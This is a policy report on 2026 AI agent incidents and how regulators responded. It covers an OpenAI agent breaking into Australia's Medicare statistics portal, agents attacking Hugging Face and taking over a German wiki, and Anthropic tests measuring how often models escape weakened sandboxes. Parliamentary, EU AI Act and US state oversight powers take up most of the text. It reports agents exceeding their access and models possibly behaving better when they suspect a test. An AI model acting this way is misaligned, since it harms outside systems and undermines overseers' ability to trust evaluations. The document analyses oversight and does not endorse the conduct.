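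These rules were revised between six and eight months after the January incident, but no more than 39 days after Anthropic started looking for incidents. Better detection could therefore have shortened the delay by months, and faster rule-making by only a few weeks. Anthropic released Opus 5 on 24 July, the day its staff identified the first three incidents and well before any of the new tests existed.

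Those tests include a misconfigured hacking exercise that the model cannot solve without going beyond its limits. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5, which came out on 22 September, was the first major release after Anthropic announced the new tests.

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports a larger test of more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. Models could solve most of the scenarios only by escaping the sandbox. The figures below give the share of scenarios in which a model used credentials or files from outside it.

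| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026) describes results that Anthropic published on 24 November from a test called Siren, which also used weakened sandboxes. The rates were lower, but the older models again did much worse. Mythos 5 had a rate of 25.8%, compared with 1.6% or less for Mythos 5.2 and the 5.5 series. Explicitly stating the rules of the environment reduced attempts to get past it, which supports the new guidance on prompts.

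The improvement is encouragingly large, but Mythos 5.2 and its public version, Fable 5.2, also said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Some of the decline could therefore be better behaviour under observation, and Anthropic accepts that this makes it harder to predict what the models will do outside tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that the new model's system card also has a section on its tendency to publish harmful content to public package registries, as Mythos 5 had done on PyPI. He complains that Anthropic's wider risk decisions still depend on judgement, and that it doesn't clearly state what score would have changed them.

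## Australia's parliamentary inquiry into OpenAI's breach of a Medicare portal

In October 2026, an Australian parliamentary committee questioned OpenAI about an incident in which an OpenAI agent broke into a government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance system. The committee had legal powers of its own, unlike METR and Redwood, which needed OpenAI's permission to investigate the separate Hugging Face attack.

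The committee was set up for a general inquiry into AI, not to investigate the breach. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) dates it to 20 August, when both houses of Parliament agreed to the inquiry. OpenAI knew about the breach by then but had not told the Australian government.

### The breach and the delays

The agent's task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that it first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a government agency. It then turned to the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, another government agency, where it found a way to run commands on the server without a password. It read parts of program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had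 reached patient records.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 June | Agent opens non-public files (early on 19 June in Australia) | 0 | – |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date | 55 | 55 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 84 | 29 |
| 19 September | The Prime Minister's office learns of the breach | 93 | 9 |
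| 6 October | OpenAI appears before the committee | 110 | 17 |
| 12 October | Committee sends early advice to the Prime Minister | 116 | 6 |
| 10 November | Government announces its response | 145 | 29 |

The Medicare breach happened 23 days before the Hugging Face attack, but OpenAI found it only after the attack, while searching old runs. If OpenAI had noticed the breach at once, it would have known before the attack that its agents might break into outside systems. METR and Redwood's inquiry could not have uncovered the breach, because the inquiry covered a different task and a period that began on 26 June.

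OpenAI emailed its notice to an address that Services Australia keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff saw the email about 36 hours later, confirmed the flaw on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The Prime Minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach only on 19 September. OpenAI was therefore responsible for 84 of the 93 days it took the news to reach the Prime Minister's office, and the government for the other 9.

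### What the committee could demand

Australian parliamentary committees can normally summon witnesses and order them to produce documents. A witness who refuses may be found in contempt. The committee cannot impose a penalty itself, but it can report the refusal to Parliament, where either house can jail a person for up to six months or fine a company up to A$25,000 under the Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987. That fine would be small for a large AI developer. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* puts OpenAI's spending on searching its old runs at about A$717,000 a day, which is more than the maximum fine every hour.

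These powers are also hard to use against people and records abroad. Sam Altman declined to appear, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He sent Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, instead, and the committee had no practical way to make Altman come from the United States. The committee could have summoned OpenAI's staff in Australia, but they may not control the agent's logs or know how the company trained it.

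The committee had more commercial leverage than legal power. OpenAI and Anthropic both wanted Australia to change its copyright law to encourage data centres and model training there, and the committee was considering that change too. This probably gave OpenAI a stronger reason to send a senior executive than the threat of a fine did. But it meant the politicians questioning OpenAI about a breach were also deciding how to attract its investment.

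Committees can hear sensitive evidence in private, and it then stays out of the public record unless the committee or Parliament authorises publication. Private evidence could help a committee learn about training methods or security flaws, but outside researchers could not check it. Kwon gave his evidence in public on 6 October, and Parliament put the video online.

The law also gives witnesses some protection by generally barring parties to an Australian lawsuit from using what a witness told Parliament to attack the witness's honesty or prove their case. This resembles the protection for witness statements in aviation, except that parliamentary witnesses usually testify on camera. An American court would not have to apply this rule, so a company facing lawsuits in the United States still has a reason to be careful.

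### What OpenAI told the committee

Kwon apologised and called the company's response "not good enough". He said OpenAI had waited to tell those affected because it wanted to understand the facts first, and that it now thought partial information was better than silence. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email.

He also told the committee that OpenAI had confirmed its agents had accessed data, some of it non-public, within at least five Australian federal and state government websites. Worldwide, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations of incidents. It was using about 7,000 processors to search roughly 50 petabytes of records going back to November 2025.

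An outside body would not have the resources to repeat that search, but it could plant records of known break-ins and check whether the search finds them. Without such a check, Kwon's statement that OpenAI had found no more incidents involving Australian websites is only as reliable as the search behind it. The same applies to the statement Anthropic's head of safeguards made to the committee, that the company had looked for unauthorised contact with Australian government systems and found none. Anthropic's first search of its hacking tests had missed an incident.

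The day after OpenAI's appearance, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, wrote that it was disappointing the committee "didn't lob a few harder questions" at Kwon, according to *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing* (Brookes, 2026). When Walsh appeared two weeks later, the deputy chair, Senator Jonno Duniam, demanded to know why he had not supplied any questions himself.

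Duniam's complaint supports Walsh's point. A committee that depends on witnesses for technical questions needs its own specialists before it interviews a company. Specialists might have suggested asking whether OpenAI had rewarded the agent for an answer that used the stolen data, and whether it had trained later models on that run. Unlike a general apology, the answers would help to show whether training had encouraged the behaviour.

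### Who examined the evidence

Australian technical staff began their investigation with the government's own systems. Services Australia's security team and its penetration testers, who try to break into systems to find flaws, confirmed the vulnerability. On 18 September, the team was still checking its logs to see whether the agent had done anything that OpenAI had not reported. The Australian Signals Directorate, the country's digital intelligence agency, contacted OpenAI and arranged a call with the company's security team in San Francisco.

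The server's logs could not show why the agent kept going after it met a barrier, but OpenAI held records that might. The company offered Services Australia a briefing and supporting evidence, which is useful but lets OpenAI choose what evidence to provide.

Accounts differ on whether the agent accessed credentials. OpenAI said in an email of 10 September that it had found no evidence of this. Báo Mới's *Australia xem xét ban hành luật quy định trách nhiệm hình sự*, a Vietnamese report that draws on a technology site, lists credentials among the material the agent retrieved. The report is third-hand and may be wrong, but stolen credentials would be serious because someone could use them to return after the agency had fixed the flaw. An investigator given both OpenAI's transcript and the server's logs could quickly settle the question.

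The government also commissioned a "rapid review". According to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), the Prime Minister's department ran it with the Signals Directorate, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and others. These agencies had far more technical expertise than the committee. But the government published only their recommendations and withheld the report and its findings, so other developers cannot learn from whatever the agencies discovered about the agent. Services Australia was also helping to review an incident that it had itself been slow to handle.

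Parliament did obtain detailed evidence about the government. On 23 November, at a senator's request, the minister responsible for Services Australia released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They show that the agency's security chief planned to ask OpenAI to agree that neither side would publicise the breach without the other's consent. Such a delay can be reasonable, because related services might have had the same flaw. But the portal had already been offline for three days, and the messages also show that staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach first. Without the documents, the public would have heard much more about OpenAI's delays than about the government's.

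### Recommendations and the government's response

The committee gave its first advice in a letter to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, six days after hearing from OpenAI. Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026) and UA.News' *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies* summarise the letter. On 10 November, Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review and announced plans for mandatory AI standards and a new safety regulator. By 2 December, the committee had published a final report with 46 recommendations, which Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes.

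| Subject | Committee's letter, 12 October | Government's plans, 10 November | Committee's final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | Prompt reports, with clear deadlines | Prompt reports under the planned standards; deadline undecided | Clear deadlines, and limits on using the reports to impose penalties |
| Outside evaluation | Independent experts placed inside companies | Companies must allow independent evaluation | Embedded evaluators with "employee-like access" |
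| Enforcement | Early access to new models for the Signals Directorate, as a condition of training them in Australia | Regulator with significant penalties; possible crime of failing to prevent harm | Compliance measures and penalties |

None of this was law by 2 December. The rapid review recommended only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, and EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the review set no rule or start date. The government planned to introduce legislation by the end of the year and hoped Parliament would pass it in early 2027. The Australian revision time had reached 167 days by 2 December and was still running.

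A reporting deadline would have helped less than the public anger about OpenAI's silence might suggest, because a company can report only what it knows about. OpenAI may not have noticed the breach for 55 of the 84 days before its email. If Australia had required a report within 15 days of discovery, as California's SB 53 does for some incidents, the notice would have been due by 27 August, 14 days before OpenAI sent it, while better monitoring could have saved nearly two months.

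Embedded evaluators could help with both delays. They could check whether a developer monitors its training runs, and they could tell the government about a breach while the company was still gathering facts. The committee's letter proposed that these experts report findings and incidents, so Australia would not have to rely on the company to disclose them. For models trained abroad, the final report suggests that companies could meet the requirement through the international network of AI safety institutes. This is sensible, since Australia is unlikely to be able to place its own staff in every American laboratory, but it would make Australia dependent on the access those institutes get.

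The final report also recommends that, when companies must report possible unauthorised activity to certain authorities, regulators should not use the reported information to penalise them. Regulators could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on the evidence they find. As in aviation, this separation should make early reports more candid, provided that a company cannot shield its original logs simply by including them in a report.

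The proposals include less detail about the tests themselves. UA.News' *Австралія розгляне обов’язкове повідомлення про інциденти з ШІ* lists six planned duties for AI companies, including controlling risks throughout development and publishing a safety framework, but none names a test or a pass mark. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation researcher at the University of Sydney, is more specific in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese’s AI safeguards push* (2026). She wants evaluations to examine how agents carry out a task as well as whether they complete it. Her suggestion closely fits this incident, because an evaluator who checked only the agent's figures on medical spending might have given the agent a perfect score.

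### How much the committee changed

Australia's government responded quickly compared with its response to an earlier AI inquiry. In 2026, it announced its plans 29 days after the new committee's letter. The earlier Senate committee on AI published its final report in November 2024, and the government took more than 16 months to respond, on 1 April 2026 (Australian Government, 2026). TechRepublic's *Australia Views OpenAI, Meta, and Google LLMs as High Risk* reports that the earlier committee also complained about technology companies' "disappointing avoidance" of its questions.

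The breach itself probably explains most of the difference. In July, before it knew about the incident, the government had already created an Office of AI to oversee national standards, and its November announcement responded to a review by its own agencies. The government described its plans as aligned with the committee's early advice, but that does not show that the advice changed them. The committee's clearest contribution was to make a senior executive explain the delay in public and to get OpenAI to commit on the record to supporting mandatory reporting.

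A committee of politicians also has trouble appearing independent of the government. Its chair, Jo Briskey, belongs to the governing Labor party. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reports an accusation that the government had vetted the October letter, and one senator's concern about interference. It is some reassurance that the deputy chair, Duniam, who is from the opposition, also signed the letter. But a board separate from government would be better placed to criticise both OpenAI's 84 days and the government's nine days.

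The inquiry also did not lead to punishment. A government taskforce was to check whether OpenAI had broken Australian law, though government sources thought this unlikely. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The lack of a police investigation need not matter to an investigator whose aim is prevention, but it means that police did not use their own powers to obtain OpenAI's records.

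### Two inquiries in the United States

American authorities are better placed to get access to OpenAI's staff and records. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, has been investigating AI laboratories, and Senator Josh Hawley has opened a separate inquiry into OpenAI.

| | Australian committee | FTC | Senator Hawley |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Advise Parliament and the government | Establish whether companies broke the law | Oversight and possible legislation |
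| Power to compel | Summonses, with little force abroad | Legal demands for documents and testimony, which a court can enforce | None by letter alone; a subpoena needs the authority of a committee or subcommittee |
| Publication | Public hearings and a report; some evidence may stay private | Usually confidential unless the FTC sues, settles or publishes a study | Largely at the senator's discretion |

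The FTC is the most likely of the three to obtain internal records that a company would rather not share. It employs technologists, though it does not specialise in testing frontier models. Its investigations can end without charges or any public account of what went wrong, so others may learn little from them.

Hawley can publicise documents much sooner, but a senator may have priorities other than finding the cause. Neither he nor the Australian committee can order a developer to change a test. They can only persuade it to, or persuade their colleagues to pass a law. The FTC can impose requirements on a single company through a settlement or a court order, and in data security cases it has often required regular outside assessments. It could include a test requirement in such an order if it had first shown that the company broke the law, or if the company had agreed to settle a claim that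 it did. An Australian statute would take longer but could cover every frontier developer operating in the country, including those that had not yet had an incident.

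## The European Union's powers to demand records and inspect models

The European Union already has the kind of law that Australia was still planning in November 2026. Its AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents and lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, demand their records and inspect their models. Wei and Heim found that as late as July 2025, only the EU and China required such reports for general-purpose AI.

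The law allows the Commission to see far more than METR and Redwood saw at OpenAI, without being invited. But its AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, could not enforce the rules until 2 August 2026, 22 days after the attack on Hugging Face began. By early December it had sent questions to companies, but there was no public sign that it had used its powers to inspect a model.

### Which incidents companies must report

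The Act defines a *serious incident* as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) points out that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The shop chatbot's false promise of a refund would almost certainly not count as a serious incident.

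Two groups of companies must report incidents. Article 73 covers providers of *high-risk systems*, such as software for hiring or policing, who normally report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred. Article 55 covers providers of *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, who report to the AI Office. These are the most capable models, and the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations is one of them. The Act requires their providers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days, while the Code of Practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets specific deadlines.

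| Harm or stage | Article 73, high-risk systems | Code of Practice, models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement of EU law | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |
| Updates on an unresolved incident | No fixed interval | Every 4 weeks |
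| Final report | No fixed deadline | 60 days after the incident is over |

The time limit starts when the company becomes aware of the incident, or of its model's part in it. On 20 July, OpenAI linked its own agents to the Hugging Face attack, so the Code's five days would have ended on 25 July, two weeks after the attack began.

The European Commission's *Article 73* also protects evidence. A provider must investigate without delay, but it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The authorities then have seven days to take appropriate measures. A rule like this would have been useful at OpenAI, where replacing a shared software store erased the agents' earlier messages. But Article 73 applies only to high-risk systems, and Article 55 has no equivalent for general-purpose models.

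Article 73 may not have much effect for some time either. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery. The Omnibus did not expressly change the deadlines in Article 73, but the article applies only to systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, and the classification rules were also postponed. In practice, the reporting duty will probably start with the others. The Omnibus did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025.

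Providers of general-purpose models have had less help in deciding what to report. The European Commission's (2025) draft guidance on Article 73 explicitly excludes them. The Commission did give them a reporting template, and act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's position that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This helps, but the AI Office that receives the report also gathers evidence for fines, and the Act does not bar it from using a report against the company that filed it. Australia's parliamentary committee recommended such a bar.

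### From a request to a fine

The Commission has a series of increasingly intrusive powers over general-purpose models, and it can move to the next power if the previous one did not produce what it needed.

| Power | What triggers it | What the provider can do |
|---|---|---|
| Request for documents and information (Article 91) | The Commission needs them to check compliance, or its scientific panel makes a well-founded request | Ask for more time |
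| Evaluation of a model (Article 92) | The information is insufficient, or the Commission is investigating a systemic risk | Question the independence of the experts |
| Interim measures | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and a provisional finding that the provider broke the Act | Challenge the decision in the EU's courts |
| Corrective measures (Article 93) | The provider is not complying, or an evaluation has raised serious concerns | Offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding |
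| Fine (Article 101) | The provider broke the rules deliberately or negligently, which includes refusing information or access | See the file, take at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings, and appeal to the courts |

The Commission can request the documents the Act requires a provider to keep, as well as any additional information it needs to assess compliance, according to Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*. After an incident, this would probably include transcripts that help show whether the provider met its duty to assess and reduce risks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline.

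The Commission can evaluate the model itself if the answers are not good enough, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts who advise it. Article 92, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, mentions access to source code and access through interfaces that let outside software query the model.

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the procedure and is much more specific. Inspectors can ask for the model's weights, internal access, access to the infrastructure that hosts the model, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while they use it. They can have every level of access that the provider's employees have, and the regulation does not limit them to that. The provider must also ensure that no technical restriction hinders a proper evaluation.

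These rules would remove several of the obstacles that METR and Redwood met at OpenAI. The Commission can make a provider switch off logging of the inspectors' activity where this is necessary to protect the evaluation. The company then could not learn which behaviour the inspectors were looking for.

Finding inspectors may be harder. When the Commission checks an outside expert's independence, it must consider any contracts the expert has had with AI providers over at least the previous 12 months. METR had recent agreements with both OpenAI and Anthropic. These agreements would not automatically rule METR out, but the people who know these incidents best might struggle to qualify. A provider can raise concerns about an expert, and the Commission may end the appointment if the provider clearly proves that the expert does not meet the criteria.

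Interim measures are the closest thing the EU has to the FAA's emergency orders. They let the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. But the Commission must first provisionally find that the provider broke the Act, whereas the FAA only had to know that a part had failed. A model can do something dangerous that nobody foresaw even if its developer followed every rule, and it is unclear what the Commission could do quickly in that case.

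The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. ZDFheute's *Künstliche Intelligenz* puts the maximum for OpenAI at just under €400 million, based on 2025 figures. A fine that large gives a company a real reason to answer, which the A$25,000 that Australia's Parliament could impose did not.

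Fines take a long time, though. The Commission normally has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each formal step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, and court cases can extend it. The nearest precedent is a case under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms. The Commission opened proceedings against the social network X in December 2023 and fined it 718 days later, in December 2025. At Anthropic's recent pace, a developer would release about 19 major models in that time.

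The public may learn very little from the Commission's use of these powers. The implementing regulation has detailed rules to protect business secrets, but no duty to publish what an evaluation found. A provider can see the file only after it receives preliminary findings, and normally only named outside lawyers and experts see the unredacted documents. The Commission could choose to publish a redacted account. If it does not, other developers would learn less from its inspectors than from METR and Redwood, even though the inspectors could have better access.

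### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq dates them to 29 August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August, which is probably more accurate because his firm represents providers and he quotes the request's title, "Simple request for information". Model providers that fail to respond face fines, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Under the Act's separate rules for AI systems, by contrast, companies may decline to answer a simple request.

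One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. According to the published descriptions, both sets were general compliance checks, not investigations of a particular incident.

Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported on 18 September that OpenAI had reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office but had filed no formal report on a May episode involving RubyGems, a public software registry. Independent researchers had made that episode public a week earlier, saying that OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm the rest of the researchers' account.

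OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki. Researchers counted 14,666 edits there by 3,103 agents between 11 May and 2 July, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI* (2026). Sources disagree about whether OpenAI reported the case. Euractiv says it did not, but ABC Color quotes a Commission spokesman confirming on 7 September that an incident report had arrived, and The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* describes it as a report on the wiki. The spokesman's confirmation is the stronger evidence, because Euractiv linked to its own coverage from early September, which may have predated the report. The spokesman would not say when OpenAI had filed it, so outsiders cannot tell whether it met the requirement to report without undue delay.

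It is also unclear whether OpenAI had to report the wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that the Code's deadlines cover security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages is not clearly either. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading "serious incident" narrowly. If so, the AI Office would receive reports of the worst cases but miss the smaller ones that came first, such as the agents' use of the wiki and RubyGems weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

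In October, the Commission appeared to turn to the incidents themselves. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises the Euronews article, reported that the AI Office had sent requests because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. However, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, described those requests as covering security, outside evaluation and monitoring, the same subjects as in August, so they may have been the same requests.

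The first incident-specific questions that Virkkunen has clearly confirmed went to the two companies on 6 November, 118 days after the Hugging Face attack began. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said companies had been filing reports, but these did not give an overall picture. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. She said the Commission could still open an investigation, so "investigation" was probably too strong a word for what had happened in October.

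The Commission had moved faster under the DSA earlier in the year. On 8 January 2026 it ordered X to keep all internal documents and data about Grok, the chatbot on its platform, until the end of the year. Grok had been producing sexualised images of real people, including children, without their consent. The Commission opened formal proceedings 18 days after the order. The order barred X from deleting the documents while officials decided what to ask for, but did not give the Commission access to them.

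The AI Act does not expressly empower the AI Office to order providers of general-purpose models to preserve records. The Office would benefit from such a power, since logs may last only 30 days and the Office took nearly four months to send questions about Hugging Face. Even a very fast order would not have saved the messages that OpenAI erased on 6 July, because nobody outside the company knew about them. To protect such messages, the EU would need a standing duty to preserve evidence, like the one in Article 73 for high-risk systems.

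The AI Office has set up channels for whistleblowers, complaints and businesses that build on other companies' models, so that they can report what companies do not. It has also appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing. It is unclear whether the office has enough staff. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that the office needed political backing, resources and technical expertise.

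American policy could also limit what the EU can inspect. ZDFheute reports that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, waited months for access to leading models because the United States had temporarily blocked their export. One EU official accepted that this could happen again, and another said that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement. Even with a legal right to a model's weights, the EU may not get them if the American government forbids the company to provide them.

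### An attack by an unreleased model

The most important question about the Act is whether it covers an attack by a model that its developer has not released. The Hugging Face attack does not fully settle this, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model but some ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The European Digital SME Alliance pointed out that GPT-5.6 Sol was already available in Europe, so OpenAI had duties under the Act for at least one of the models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) concludes that the attack was reportable but that future ones may not be.

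If all the agents had run on the research model, the wording of the Act would favour OpenAI. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Article 2(8) also exempts research and testing before release. This exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that term for planned trials, so an accidental escape would not count.

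A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but would apply them once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This would be a sensible rule, but it is hard to find in the text. The definition depends on what the developer is using the model for and whether it is on the market, and neither changes when the model escapes.

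The Commission also told Soares that a provider's duties run from the start of a model's large pre-training run until the model is retired. This position has a better legal basis, at least for a model that the developer later releases. But OpenAI shut down its research model, and a model that never reaches the market may never have had a "provider" in the Act's sense. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares there was no clear consensus on how the powers apply to models still in testing. He described the Act as "product legislation", built around the moment when a product goes on the market.

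The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models treat everything that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as a single model. If the research model shared a pre-training run with a model that OpenAI had released, the Commission could argue that the research model was an unreleased version of one already on the market. Only OpenAI's records can establish whether the two shared a run, and OpenAI removed from METR and Redwood's report context about how it had trained the research model.

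The same uncertainty affects inspection, because Article 92 gives access only to general-purpose models as the Act defines them. If the research model qualified, OpenAI could not refuse on the grounds that it had encrypted the model. Inspectors could ask for the weights and run the experiments that METR and Redwood could not. If the research model did not qualify, inspectors could still examine Sol and demand the records of its part in the attack. Sol's agents shared a message board with the research model's agents, so these records would show much of what the research model did, but inspectors could not use them to test why it did so.

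Until a court decides, a developer could reasonably argue that an attack carried out only by an unreleased model was neither reportable nor open to inspection. The EU could remove this doubt by requiring reporting and allowing inspection whenever a model reaches an outside system without permission, whether or not the model has been released.

### How a finding could change a test

If the AI Office found out why a model had attacked someone, and the finding showed that a new test was needed, that test could become part of the rules in several ways.

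| Route | Who decides | Legal or observed time |
|---|---|---|
| Company safety framework | The provider | Review at least every 12 months, and sooner after some incidents and near misses |
| Corrective measure or binding commitment | The Commission, for one provider | No fixed time |
| Guidelines | The Commission | The draft guidance on Article 73 appeared more than seven weeks after the final version was due |
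| Delegated act | The Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects | Three months for objections, which either can extend by three, plus drafting |
| Amendment of the Act | Parliament and the Council | 250 days for the Omnibus, from proposal to taking effect |
| Code of Practice | The AI Office, outside drafters and signatories | 283 days to write the first version |
| Harmonised standards | European standards bodies | More than two years: the Commission asked for them in May 2023, and the bodies missed an April 2025 deadline |

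The Code requires signatories to reassess their frameworks when serious incidents or near misses, involving their own models or similar ones, suggest that a risk is unacceptable. In principle, the Hugging Face attack should have led other signatories to check their own tests. Signatories must send any confirmed update to the AI Office within five business days. But each company still writes its own tests, and a review need not lead to a change. Companies can act quickly after an incident. On 16 September, 11 days after it had confirmed the wiki incident, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misalignment, though this changed how it reports incidents and not how it tests models.

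The Commission can issue guidelines to explain existing duties, but not to create new ones. It could use them to state when a model's escape from a test counts as a serious incident, which would help the AI Office more than another round of questions. The Commission can also use delegated acts to change certain technical parts of the law, including what providers must document about their evaluations. Such a change could force a company to disclose whether its test tasks were solvable.

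Harmonised standards are a poor route for responding to the incidents of 2026. The standards under development cover high-risk systems, not frontier models, and their delay was one of the reasons for the Omnibus. The law firm Freshfields mentions another possible starting point, a review of the incident-reporting rules by the AI Board, which represents the member states. But the board only advises the Commission, which would still have to use one of the other routes.

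A detailed test for frontier models belongs in the Code, which already sets out how signatories should evaluate them. If revising the Code took as long as writing it, Anthropic would release about seven major models in the meantime. A revision confined to one test should be much quicker, but the Act sets no deadline for it, and the Commission does not seem to be in a hurry. Soares reports that when journalists asked in September about Anthropic's call to slow AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. By 2 December, no EU evaluation requirement appeared to have changed because of the Hugging Face attack, so the revision time had passed 144 days and was still increasing.

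Binding commitments look like the best way to shorten it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators spell out what they could require, such as restricting a model's internet access until its developer has fixed a safety problem. OpenAI could offer its own ban on live internet access in frontier training as a commitment. If the Commission made it binding, the company could no longer drop the rule at will, and the AI Office would have wording already tested in practice that it could propose for the Code.

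## State reporting laws and proposed investigation boards in the United States

American governments mostly know only what AI developers tell them, whereas the European Commission can demand a developer's records. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require developers to report the most serious AI incidents, but none of these laws creates a body to investigate them. Two bills in Congress would create such a body. The last federal board with a similar job, the Cyber Safety Review Board, could not require anyone to give it evidence and lasted less than three years.

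### Three state laws with one definition

California's SB 53 came first, and the other two states adopted much of its wording. All three laws cover *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, ten times the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The heaviest duties apply to *large frontier developers*, those with revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year.

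California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

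A *catastrophic risk* is a foreseeable risk that a model will help kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. The same four events appear in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the state's RAISE Act, and in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

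| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reports | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident happened | 72 hours after having reason to believe it |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and Attorney General |
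| What the state receives | Short incident report; regular summaries of risks from internal use | The same | The same, plus a redacted audit report |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
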